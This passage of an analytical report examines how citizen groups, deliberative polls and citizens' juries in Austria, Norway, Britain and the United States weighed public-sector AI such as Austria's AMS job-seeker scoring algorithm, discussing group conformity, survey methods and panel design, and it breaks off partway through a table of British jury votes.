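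| B: staff and volunteers, civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3 of 4 | No | 0 of 4 |
| C: counsellors and a job trainer | 1.3 | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| D: former job-seekers | 2.7 | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| E: job-seekers | 1.3 | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| F: job-seekers | 1.6 | 4 of 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| G: counselling and training staff | 2.3 | 2 of 4 | No | 1 of 4 |
| H: job trainers and colleagues | 4.0 | 0 of 5 | No | 0 of 5 |
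| People alone | 3.2 | 4 of 12 | None | 2 of 12 |

Eleven of the 31 group members changed their votes after discussion, six from no to yes and five from yes to no, so total support rose only from 10 to 11. Among the people who reasoned alone, two changed their votes, both to no.

Four groups unanimously opposed the system before they saw any cards. The AMS algorithm was already notorious in Austria, which may have contributed to this, and a less controversial system might have produced more open discussions.

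Three other groups began with a majority but were not unanimous, and in all three the minority's position won. In contrast, when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel studied American criminal juries in the 1960s, they found that the majority on the first ballot nearly always prevailed. Three small groups are too few to overturn that finding.

Group F's verdict is the strangest, because the group rejected the system although most of its members favoured it both before and after the discussion. Some members had stopped talking, and perhaps the one or two opponents had the most to say.

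Seven of the 31 privately disagreed with their own group's verdict. It matters to a public agency whether people in that position still accept a decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people faced policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore a display of other people's experiences alongside their predicted support for the policy found the decisions more legitimate and understood the other side better. An agency could also use such a tool to make a bad decision more acceptable, so it does not replace a fair hearing beforehand.

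### An argument, a disagreement and a surrender

All four members of Group B ended up opposing the system because of its weights, although three had started out in favour, hoping it would relieve staff. One of these supporters read the cards and was shocked that men scored higher than women and that care obligations counted only for women, calling this ideology from a time that should be long gone. Another supporter conceded that these were strong arguments. When somebody asked what the real benefit would be, the only answer was that staff could quickly find a box for each person.

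Schmude and colleagues treat this as a good example of reasoned argument, and it mostly is, since the speaker had changed position because of facts that the others could check. But those facts did not quite support the conclusion that the system favoured men. A lower score could have brought a woman more support or less, depending on which threshold she fell below, and the members would have needed to know what each group received to judge that. The researchers also wonder what would have happened if such a persuasive member had argued for the system.

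All three members of Group D had voted no, but then they disagreed. One argued that the system could start from unalterable facts, such as four years of schooling, and leave a human to add the rest. Another replied that there were no unalterable facts in this area. The third tried to mediate by weighing the arbitrariness of an individual official against an incomplete picture of a person. They ran out of time and settled the matter by majority vote.

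The member who had defended the system then voted for it in private, so the discussion had produced one supporter in a group that began with none. The three relied more on their own experience than on the cards, and more cards would probably not have led them to agree. One of them had found the cards confusing but called exchanges like this the centrepiece of the study.

The retired volunteers in Group A moved in the opposite direction. Their one supporter said that a system with some mistakes was still better than sitting opposite a counsellor who dislikes you. This is a serious argument, and people who have experienced discrimination seem to find a similar one convincing, but the group did not examine it. One member said AI was coming whether they liked it or not, and another pointed out that it would no longer affect them. They had concentrated on the cards about data and paid little attention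 to the weights that had changed Group B's view.

Two members then openly gave way. One voted yes "because I want an overall solution" but said they had not changed their mind, and the other voted yes while leaning towards no. Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, because the members voiced their doubts and nobody believed the group was unanimous, but it seems fair to call it conformity.

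Both also ticked yes on the anonymous slips afterwards. They may have come to believe in the choice they had just made aloud, or wanted to be consistent. The secret ballot did not undo the effect of the discussion, although organisers might expect it to.

### Why the job-seekers gave up

Both groups of job-seekers, E and F, more or less stopped working on the cards. One member thought a card probably had the answer but said, "I don't know, I'm too stupid for that." Another had nothing to add because everything had already been said. The eight members got an average of 1.5 tasks right, about what guessing would produce. Four of them became less confident in their vote, compared with one of the other 23 group members.

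Schmude and colleagues blame the texts on the cards and the atmosphere in the groups. Members of both groups found the texts very difficult, and one compared them to letters from a court, where you understand every word but not the context. The members also did not know each other well enough to ask for help without embarrassment. Some kept quiet for fear of being judged, and others let the rest do the work.

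The difficulty of the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Group C's counsellors and trainer scored no better than Group E but kept talking. Unemployment in itself can't be the whole explanation either, because the only job-seeker interviewed alone, a 28-year-old graduate, solved three tasks and raised their rating from 1 to 4. Members of Groups E and F had to work out, in front of strangers and a researcher, why a man in their own position would get a low score. This may have mattered, although the study did not test it.

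Their silence also affected what the study appears to show about job-seekers. Both job-seeker groups rejected the system, but four of their eight members privately wanted it. In the four groups of people who work in the field, only two of the 16 members did. An agency that read only the group verdicts would think that job-seekers and counsellors agreed.

### When groups reason better than individuals

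Groups do better than individuals on some problems. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students solved the puzzle alone, while 75% of groups did.

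Once someone explains why the 7 matters, everyone else can see that it does. Harald's score is similar, but someone has to calculate it before anyone can explain it, and nobody in the groups finished the calculation. The vote on the algorithm is different because, although a group can check whether the model deducts points for age, no member can prove to the others that an employment service should or should not do so.

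When group members split up the reading, they may overlook information that only some of them have. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose the best of several candidates for a student office. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about that candidate's merits among the members, fewer than a quarter did, because people mostly discussed what they all knew. A member of Group B similarly worried that it was not enough for everyone to read only a part. A facilitator could reduce the risk by asking each person to report what only they had read.

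Group size may also matter. According to an article from the innovation foundation Nesta, argument works best among four people or fewer, when the conversation can flow back and forth. The results from the Austrian groups neither confirm nor refute this, since one of the two groups of five had perfect scores and the other, made up of job-seekers, fell silent.

Schmude and colleagues found only one earlier study, in criminal justice, that compared groups with individuals in a similar way. In it, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people work alone or together in a chatroom, using AI to assess whether offenders would reoffend. Working in a group made little difference to how well they understood the AI. However, the participants were not deciding whether anyone should use the AI.

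In the 2026 journal version of the Austrian study, Schmude and colleagues conclude that groups rely heavily on social dynamics. This fits the contrast between colleagues who corrected each other and strangers who gave up. An organiser who uses the same cards but ignores who is grouped with whom may therefore get quite different results.

### What a facilitator can do about conformity

In Austria, the researcher was in the room but largely let the groups run their own discussions. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that a dissenter may need very little help. Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and his subjects repeated that answer more than a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the subjects went wrong only about a quarter as often.

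Three of the four members of Group A voted no on their first slips, but they did not know they agreed because the researcher collected the slips only at the end of the session. If someone had read out the result before the discussion, the lone supporter would have had to persuade three people who knew they were in the majority. In Group F, the only opponent would have learned from the same announcement that the other four disagreed. A facilitator could reduce this pressure by asking for the best argument on each side before announcing the count.

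Schmude and colleagues suggest assigning roles, such as a devil's advocate who has to oppose whatever view the group is leaning towards, and cite earlier work in which this helped discussion. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. If organisers can find people who really disagree, inviting them is probably better than assigning someone to disagree.

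The researchers also propose starting with a short joint exercise to build trust, such as Wason's puzzle. This could work well with people who like puzzles. But most people get Wason's puzzle wrong, so it seems a risky way to start with someone who already feels too stupid for the cards, and an easier puzzle would do.

They also suggest connecting the system to participants' own lives. That might have helped Group A, whose members said the matter no longer concerned them. But Group D argued at length although none of its members were looking for work at the time, while the job-seekers, who had the most at stake, withdrew.

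Organisers have little evidence to help them choose among these measures. Nesta notes that very little comparative data supports even common beliefs, such as the belief that meeting in person is better than meeting online. Its Centre for Collective Intelligence has begun testing formats.

### Reading alone before talking

Schmude and colleagues recommend combining individual and group settings. Several people who had worked alone wished they had heard other views, and one said that making up your own mind is also a drawback because others may see the matter completely differently. People in groups heard other views but rarely had enough quiet to work through a calculation.

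A 2009 study by Michelle Smith and colleagues gives some idea of the best order for individual and group reasoning. Genetics students answered a question alone, discussed it with their neighbours and then answered a similar one alone. The share of correct answers rose from 52% on the first question to 73% on the new one, which suggests that students had understood something rather than copied an answer. Because the questions had right answers, the result supports this order more for learning how the AMS algorithm works than for deciding whether to have it.

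A panel could start by giving each member time alone with the cards and one worked case, with someone available to help those who get stuck. Members would then vote in private and write down their main reason before anyone speaks. This might have kept Group A's doubts in the discussion, because a person who has written down an objection can read it out even after the conversation has moved on.

Participants would vote in private again after the discussion, and the panel would publish both counts with the reasons for and against. For Group F, an agency would learn that three of the five job-seekers wanted the system their group had rejected, and the agency could ask them why.

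## Whether informed discussion changes opinions: the Norwegian deliberative poll

In Vienna, eleven of the 31 people who discussed the AMS algorithm in groups changed their votes. It is hard to say why, because everyone in the study received the same explanation. A deliberative poll in Norway had a comparison group. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who spent a day on the subject became clearly more willing to let public agencies use AI.

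The political scientist James Fishkin, one of Arnesen's co-authors, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. These polls survey participants before and after discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses them as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users, and reports that substantial changes in average opinion are not unusual in such polls. Some change in the Norwegian poll was therefore unsurprising.

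The participants considered the use of AI in three decisions. The first was which people on sick leave NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, should invite to a meeting about returning to work. AI could help by predicting how long each person will be away. The other two decisions were where to settle refugees and which prisoners to release on parole. Officials made all three without AI, as Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI*, a policy brief on the project, so participants were judging hypothetical uses.

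The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population register and recruited 207 of them. Of these, 118 discussed AI and 89 formed the control group. Everyone received briefing material in advance and attended a five-hour online event in June or September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

Participants met in small groups on a Stanford University platform with an automated moderator. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how this software ran a later poll, controlling the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not volunteered to talk and intervening if anyone was uncivil. Each Norwegian group voted on two questions for the experts, and a researcher asked the most popular ones in a joint session. The groups then repeated the process with new discussion points and took the survey again.

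### Subtracting the control group's change

Participants rated their support for each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 meaning neither and 5 meaning "support somewhat". On the sick-leave meetings, the AI group's average rose from 4.32 to 5.17, an increase of 0.86 before rounding.

Some of that rise might have happened anyway, perhaps because of something in the news or because people answer differently the second time. The control group, whose average rose from 4.00 to 4.06, gives an idea of how much. Subtracting its rise of 0.06 from 0.86 leaves 0.80, the estimated effect of the event.

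This method is called difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, because the method compares only how much each one changed. But it assumes that without the event, the AI group would have changed as much as the control group did.

The researchers made the same comparison with a regression, which also shows how uncertain the result is. For the sick-leave meetings, their equation is

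support = 4.03 + 0.26*A* + 0.04*T* + 0.85*AT*

*A* is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for the control group, and *T* is 1 after the event and 0 before it. Both are 0 for the control group before the event, which leaves 4.03. Both are 1 for the AI group after the event, so all the terms apply and add up to 5.18. The last term applies only to the AI group after the event, so its coefficient, 0.85, is the estimated effect. It differs from 0.80 apparently because the regression includes only people who rated all three decisions.

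| Decision | AI group | Control group | Difference between the changes | Regression estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 | 0.80 | 0.85 (0.28) |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 | 0.88 | 0.94 (0.25) |
| Parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 (0.32) |

The differences in the table come from unrounded averages. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the regression estimates for refugees and parole the other way round, apparently because two column labels were swapped. The constant in each equation should be close to the control group's first average, but the column labelled "refugee" has a constant of 3.53, close to the parole average (3.49), and the column labelled "parole" has 4.24, close to the refugee average (4.19). The mistake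 hardly affects the conclusion because the two estimates are so similar.

With a standard error of 0.28, the effect on the sick-leave question probably lies between 0.3 and 1.4 points. An effect of zero is very unlikely, but the event may have made people only slightly more favourable or moved them by more than a full step on the scale. The calculation treats every answer as if it came from a different person, which probably overstates the uncertainty because someone's second answer tends to resemble their first. But members of the same small group influence one another, so 118 participants provide less independent evidence than 118 people who never met.

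After the deliberative poll, the average participant somewhat supported AI for sick-leave meetings and refugees. The average view of AI for parole moved from slightly against to slightly in favour.

### What the control group did

The control group also read briefing material, met in small groups and questioned experts, but their topic was carbon capture and storage. This makes them a better comparison than people who stayed at home. If any pleasant day with experts made people friendlier towards new technology, the control group should also have become more favourable to AI, but its views barely changed. The design cannot rule out that people in the AI group guessed which answers the organisers wanted, since only they had spent the day on AI.

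Arnesen's brief says only that participants "were divided" between the topics, while the supplement describes random assignment to the small discussion groups. If people had been able to choose their topic, those who chose AI might have been readier to like it. The AI group reported knowing slightly more about AI at the start, but this was the only reliable difference among the 18 characteristics that the researchers tested together, and chance alone would produce about one. Such a small difference would also not easily explain a jump of 0.8 points by the end.

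Another Norwegian deliberative poll suggests that the format does not make people like whatever they discuss. *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies* (Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions of five ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The participants may have been the same people who served as Arnesen's control group. Compared with a control group, they gave higher ratings to only one of the five methods, by 0.29 points on a four-point scale. Answers of "do not know" and "no opinion" fell by 71%. Participants became more certain of their views but changed direction only slightly, according to an earlier summary of the poll, Andersen, Merk and Tvinnereim's *Synthesis report on public perceptions from WP 3* (2023). The increase in support for AI therefore probably came from something in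 the material, the experts' answers or the discussions about AI.

### Who accepted the invitation

Fewer than one in 100 of the people drawn from the register took part. The researchers could use register data to compare participants with everyone else in the draw, which few surveys can do. The two groups were similar in gender, place of birth and income, but 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 37% of all the people drawn. Participants were also more likely to have voted in the last national election (81% against 69%), and only 9% were over 70, compared with 16%.

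Arnesen and colleagues reweighted the results to give more influence to underrepresented people and found essentially the same effects. However, they weighted by age, gender and county, not by education or voting, where the participants differed most from the population. In international surveys, people with less education are more sceptical of government AI, so a fully representative group would probably have started with less support. Its opinions might have changed just as much, but the weighted results do not show whether they would have.

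The poll was part of a research project called fAIrgov, which also studied what makes people willing to deliberate. According to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the page for fAIrgov's closing conference in 2025, people are more willing when they are paid more or do not have to reveal their opinions publicly. Privacy might be especially important to people on sick leave or out of work. The supplement's summary of participants covers their age, gender, education and politics, but not whether they had dealt with NAV.

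### Does knowledge raise support?

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that participants became more supportive after learning more about the three decisions. They present this as experimental evidence for the finding in earlier surveys that people who know more about AI support it more.

Participants did say they knew more after the event. They rated their knowledge on a five-point scale, shown here with 1 as none and 5 as "very good knowledge". (The supplement numbers the scale the other way, so its averages fall as knowledge rises.) In the AI group, the average rating for knowledge of how NAV chooses people for meetings rose from 2.11 to 2.48, while the control group's fell from 2.03 to 1.92, a difference of 0.48 between the changes. The same difference was 0.52 for the settlement of refugees and 0.38 for AI and machine learning.

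These gains are modest. Even after five hours, the average participant rated their knowledge of NAV's procedure about halfway between "little" and "somewhat good". The gains are also self-reported, and in experiments in recruitment and lending, people's ratings of their own understanding poorly predicted their test scores. The AI group may have learned more than it reported, or may only have felt more familiar with the subject.

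A bigger problem is that the event changed several things at once. People read the material, listened to experts and talked to strangers, and any of these could have raised support even if the gain in knowledge did not. An expert who comes across as sensible, for example, may reassure people without teaching them much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the whole event increased support, but only weak evidence that knowledge was the reason.

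Researchers can separate the effects of a deliberative poll's different parts. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments, by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2022, that did this with other polls. In a poll on AI in welfare, one group could get only the reading material, another could also hear from the experts, and a third could take part in the full programme. Testing what participants had learned would also show whether those who learned most changed their opinions most, although open-minded people might do more of both without the learning causing the change.

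The other evidence from fAIrgov has the same weakness. The project surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators in Norway. Administrators said they knew the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees, while citizens said they knew the least and were the most sceptical. But administrators also have different interests from citizens, since the software might make their work easier and will rarely decide anything about them. The project also found that citizens' knowledge and support had both grown over the years. Both increases could easily have a common cause, such as citizens using AI themselves.

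Some evidence suggests that knowledge does not always raise support. In an American survey, people who understood a fairness rule better liked it slightly less, and one group in Vienna turned against the AMS algorithm when they read its weights. The effect probably depends heavily on what people learn. They may become more favourable to software if they learn how crudely officials make decisions today, but may not if they learn that mothers lose points.

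### Why Norway and Vienna came out differently

Support rose in Norway, yet seven of the eight Vienna groups rejected the scoring system. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because support on the private slips in Vienna barely changed, going from 10 to 11 of the 31 group members. The Norwegians also never had to agree on a verdict, which spared them some of the pressure that made two of the retired volunteers in Vienna give way. The difference in average opinion, which rose in Norway but barely moved in Vienna, still has to be explained.

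The stakes of a decision seem to affect how much people support the use of AI, but they do not explain why discussion moved opinion in Norway. NAV's decision is milder than the AMS's, since an unnecessary invitation to a meeting takes up somebody's afternoon, whereas a low AMS score could have denied them a training course. The Norwegian data allow a partial test of whether this difference matters, because participants were also asked about parole, where the stakes are high. They supported AI less for parole than for the other two uses, both before and after discussion. Nesta likewise reports that the British public supports AI in healthcare but opposes it in criminal justice. But the Norwegian participants' support for AI in parole rose by at least as much as their support for the other two uses.

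The Norwegian uses were also hypothetical. The survey asked whether NAV "should be open to using" AI, and someone could agree with that and still reject every system NAV later proposed. In Vienna, people voted on a particular system and could read that it deducted points for care obligations only from women. This difference may well be the most important one, but the experiment cannot test it because none of its three uses involved an existing Norwegian system. Organisers could test this by giving half the participants a real scoring formula.

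The briefing material may have favoured AI. In a policy brief for a different audience, Arnesen writes that AI could "refine" NAV's selection and improve the settlement of refugees, but notes that predicting reoffending is controversial abroad. If the participants' material had the same slant, we would expect a smaller rise for parole, but the results show no sign of that. This evidence is only indirect. Everyone in the AI group received the same material, so a proper test would need a second version.

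Norwegians' trust in their government cannot have caused the change alone, because the control group was also Norwegian and its opinions hardly changed, and both groups started close to neutral. Trust may still have helped by making participants readier to believe the experts, and it also seemed to help in Schmager and colleagues' interviews about a NAV service. The poll's researchers measured trust, so they could check whether more trusting participants changed their opinions more. Comparing Norway with Austria would require holding the same event in both countries.

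The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) brought together 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in public services. They were positive overall, but advised the authorities to start where the consequences are small and to be cautious with predictive analytics, which would include forecasting how long someone will be on sick leave. Another fAIrgov experiment, with 4,569 participants, found that people saw teachers and officials who used AI as less warm and less competent. Someone might therefore support AI in a survey and still be disappointed to meet an official who relies on it.

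### Later deliberative polls on AI

A larger poll in October 2023 found a similar shift in general attitudes. Meta ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Chang and colleagues report how many participants thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Rise in percentage points | Share before | Share after |
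|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany | 4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

These are changes among the participants, without subtracting the change in the control group of 1,108 people. The organisers asked survey respondents whether they were interested in taking part, then invited some of those who said yes and kept the others as controls, so the two groups were initially similar in their interest. But only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener than the controls.

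Over the weekend, participants became more optimistic about the technology and also more aware of a serious flaw in it. Of all the survey's statements about AI, the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data gained the most agreement across the four countries, with increases of more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so some of the new optimism may have come from trying these tools.

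Chatbots differ greatly from job-seeker scoring because people choose to use them. A poll in October 2025 covered a more similar subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. They considered how to regulate such software, not whether to adopt it, so more support for the law would not mean more support for the software and could well mean less. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

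In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk work and were cautious about complex medical or financial tasks. They were more open to letting agents act independently if users had controls such as final approval. A caseworker's sign-off on a score is a similar safeguard, but the agency controls it, not the job-seeker.

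The same Stanford lab was involved in all of these polls. The Norwegian poll used the lab's platform, and two of the lab's members co-wrote the study. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 poll. A repeat of the Norwegian experiment by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable, though neither the lab's involvement nor Meta's makes the results wrong.

It is less clear whose opinions change. In the 2023 poll, people who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals than those who had, but the two groups usually moved towards each other after discussion. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a 2025 conference paper by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, describes it as an open question whether optimism grows equally across age groups, genders and levels of education and income. An agency would particularly need to know this about people on low incomes, who are more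 likely to need its help and, in Britain at least, start out more sceptical of AI in welfare.

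## Citizens' juries, workshops and assemblies: how recommendations are produced

Citizens' juries and assemblies usually end with recommendations, unlike the Norwegian deliberative poll, which measured how opinions changed and did not require participants to agree on any advice. Organisers set a question, recruit members, arrange for them to hear witnesses and talk in small groups, and then help them draft an answer and vote on it. Choices at each step can bias the result, often unintentionally.

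Four projects illustrate this. None of them dealt with software for benefits or job-seekers, so they are only indirect evidence about welfare.

| Project | Members | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA jury, Britain, 2018 | 25 to 29 people, four days | Automated decisions in recruitment, health care and criminal justice | Conditions for using such systems |
| Manchester and Coventry juries, 2019 | Two juries of 18, five days each | Whether AI should explain itself if that makes it less accurate | Votes on three systems in each of four scenarios |
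| Norwegian workshop, 2025 | 26 people in five groups | Three imaginary public services | Eight pieces of advice |
| Snohomish County assembly, Washington State, 2026 | 29 people at the end, three weekends | How the county government should use AI | 35 recommendations |

### Setting the question

According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, its jurors had to answer the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The words "if any" allowed the jury to answer that such use was never appropriate.

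The Snohomish question was less open. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly. The League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. This assumes that the county will use AI and that efficiency is the aim. One member said in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that she had hoped to stop everything but now understood that this was "completely not an option".

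The county was already using AI, for example to help emergency call staff decide what to ask, so a question that ignored this would have been rather artificial. But a panel can also advise an agency to stop doing something, and the wording used gave members little encouragement to consider that option.

Organisers also have to decide what is off topic. Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI partly because of its effect on the environment, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to concentrate on the set question and what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some discussion the facilitators included them in the final report as an appendix. Readers can look for additions like this one to judge whether a question was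 too narrow, though objections from less determined members will not appear in the report.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describes the ideal question as specific and involving trade-offs. The Manchester and Coventry juries were asked such a question: "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" It gets a definite answer, but it assumes that requiring explanations reduces accuracy. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off. An employment service would need to compare a points table like Austria's with a more complex model before asking a jury to choose between them.

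### Recruiting the members

Drawing members by lot usually takes two steps. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius first mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses in the county, then used software called Panel to draw 40 people from those who replied, so that the group resembled the county's population. The second draw can correct an imbalance in age or place of residence, but not in interest in the subject, since people who do not care about AI rarely reply.

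According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Civic Genius also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. It paid members $500 for about 40 hours and provided childcare. A panel on benefits would need such measures even more, because the people it most needs to hear from may have the least time and money to spare.

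Van der Veer and colleagues recruited the two British juries through advertisements on a job website and a volunteering website, rather than by lot. From 451 applications, they picked 36 people to match the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Thirty-two of the 36 came through the job website, so the juries may well have included more people looking for work than a lottery would have produced.

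They also matched applicants by opinion, which few panels do. Before the juries met, 64% of the jurors were not very comfortable or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions, the same share as in the RSA's national poll. Readers who suspect that a panel attracted enthusiasts can check a figure like this much more easily than a claim that the group was "diverse".

People also drop out. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of an event about the Snohomish assembly, describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. Barrett and Greene report that 32 of them came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. More than a quarter of those drawn therefore missed the vote, and a breakdown of the original 40 by age and gender does not show whether the remaining 29 resembled the county.

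### Choosing and questioning witnesses

Most members know little about the subject when they arrive, so the witnesses have considerable influence. The AI company DeepMind funded the RSA jury, so both the choice of speakers and the recommendations deserve scrutiny. An advisory board helped the RSA design the process and was meant to keep it independent. The jury's conclusions do not appear to favour technology companies, since they include external audits and a legal requirement to explain decisions. But the RSA reports that the process seemed to calm some of the more alarmist concerns, and an outsider cannot tell whether this was due to better information or the selection of friendly experts.

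The Manchester and Coventry juries had stronger safeguards. Three people with no stake in the outcome checked the scenarios, witness briefs and presentations for bias towards accuracy or explanation. The organisers also published the materials. Some witnesses argued for a position, while others gave a neutral account.

The witnesses differed between the scenarios in a way that may have affected the votes. Those on health included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those on recruitment and criminal justice were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts. The jurors therefore heard from a patient but not from a job applicant whom recruitment software had rejected. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation. A panel on job-seeker scoring could easily repeat the mistake by inviting only a statistician, a lawyer and the head of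 the employment service.

Members in Snohomish County were writing rules for county staff, but they did not hear from anyone who worked for the county. They heard from academics, a city councillor who works for Dell, a former prime minister of Norway, and Al Hleileh, the head of the public procurement company Civic Marketplace. The county's communications director told KNKX that this was to protect the independence of the process. County councillor Nate Nehring had wanted people from the IT department to attend, and several members asked why they could not question staff. Hearing the officials and then discussing the evidence without them would have protected the members' independence without depriving them of the officials' evidence.

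A panel's questions show what its members thought was missing. RSA jurors asked how to retrain an algorithm, how they could challenge a decision and who was profiting. Hleileh recalled that the Snohomish members wanted to know whether AI could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate", and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a benefit decision. His recollection is flattering and appeared in an article that his company supported, but the questions are good. A job-seeker wrongly given a low score would want to put the first one to an agency that advertises 80% accuracy.

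If organisers keep a full list of questions, anyone can check which ones the witnesses answered. The British researchers made this possible by transcribing the plenary sessions and sorting the jurors' questions by scenario and topic.

### Work in small groups

Small groups give quiet people a chance to speak. In Snohomish, eight facilitators moved members between tables and had them talk in pairs before addressing a larger group. The same approach might have helped the job-seekers in Vienna who stopped talking in front of strangers.

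Facilitators can also influence a group through the exercises they choose. On the second weekend, members acted out scenes about AI, including one in which somebody phoned the emergency services about a heart attack and got an obtuse automated operator. They then wrote recommendations based on the experience, and one member said that pretty much everybody hated AI calls. They may well have hated them beforehand, but KNKX mentions no scene in which a tired human operator makes a mistake that software would have caught. If a panel's exercises show failures on only one side, they probably influence its recommendations to some extent.

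The Norwegian Board of Technology wrote the three cases, moderated all five groups with its own staff, and summarised the discussions. The Board would not be running any of the services, so it had no obvious reason to favour them, but a moderator who helped to write a case may find it hard to stay neutral when someone calls it unrealistic. The British juries avoided this by using facilitators from an American non-profit organisation, the Jefferson Center, and by excluding the people who ran the juries from the analysis of what jurors had said.

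### Drafting

Organisers also choose who writes the recommendations. Youngblood said in HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) that assembly members would start with a blank page instead of a template. Members put ideas on the classroom walls, commented on them with sticky notes and edited the wording on screens before voting.

Members who start from scratch have more freedom, but they also depend on whatever examples they have just heard. Reports about nearby city officials using ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly, and several of its recommendations concern emails and chatbots. One of the three Norwegian cases was about using predictions to intervene in young people's lives, and one of the eight pieces of advice is to be cautious about prediction. Neither panel discussed whether a scoring system should count care obligations, presumably because nobody had shown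 them one that did.

Participants at different tables in Snohomish came up with similar ideas, which Youngblood took as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. The tables were not independent, which weakens this evidence. Participants had heard the same witnesses, and the facilitators had moved people between tables.

Staff who tidy up a draft can change its meaning, for instance by merging a demand for a ban with a demand for caution. Publishing the first drafts alongside the final text would let others check for such changes. The British jurors also wrote reports in their own words. The researchers could compare these reports with their own analysis, but they never asked the jurors to confirm that analysis.

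### Voting

In Snohomish, a proposal needed the support of 80% of the members for approval. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The report also lists proposals with between 50% and 80% support as having "broad support".

One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, narrowly failed with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. Eleven of the 40 people originally drawn were absent, and their votes could easily have changed the result. The high threshold ensures that recommendations have wide support, but it also lets six people block a proposal that 23 want. The assembly did list the proposals that fell short, so readers can at least see where this happened.

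Members voted anonymously but could watch the count in real time. Someone who has not yet voted may be tempted to join a large majority, much as two of the retired volunteers in Vienna gave way to their group. Showing the result only after everyone had voted would have removed the temptation without any drawback.

The same organisation often designs a process and evaluates it. HeraldNet described the planned evaluation of the Snohomish assembly as independent, but the evaluator, FIDE North America, also advised on the design. Its knowledge of the process is useful, but it would partly be assessing its own work.

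### Accuracy or explanation: the British votes

The Manchester and Coventry jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, choosing candidates for a job and assessing whether offenders would reoffend. For each use they chose between three imaginary systems:

- **System A** always shows how it reached a decision but is less accurate than a human expert.
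- **System B** is as accurate as an expert, and people can tell which facts matter to it but not how.
- **System C** is more accurate than an expert but gives no explanation.

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
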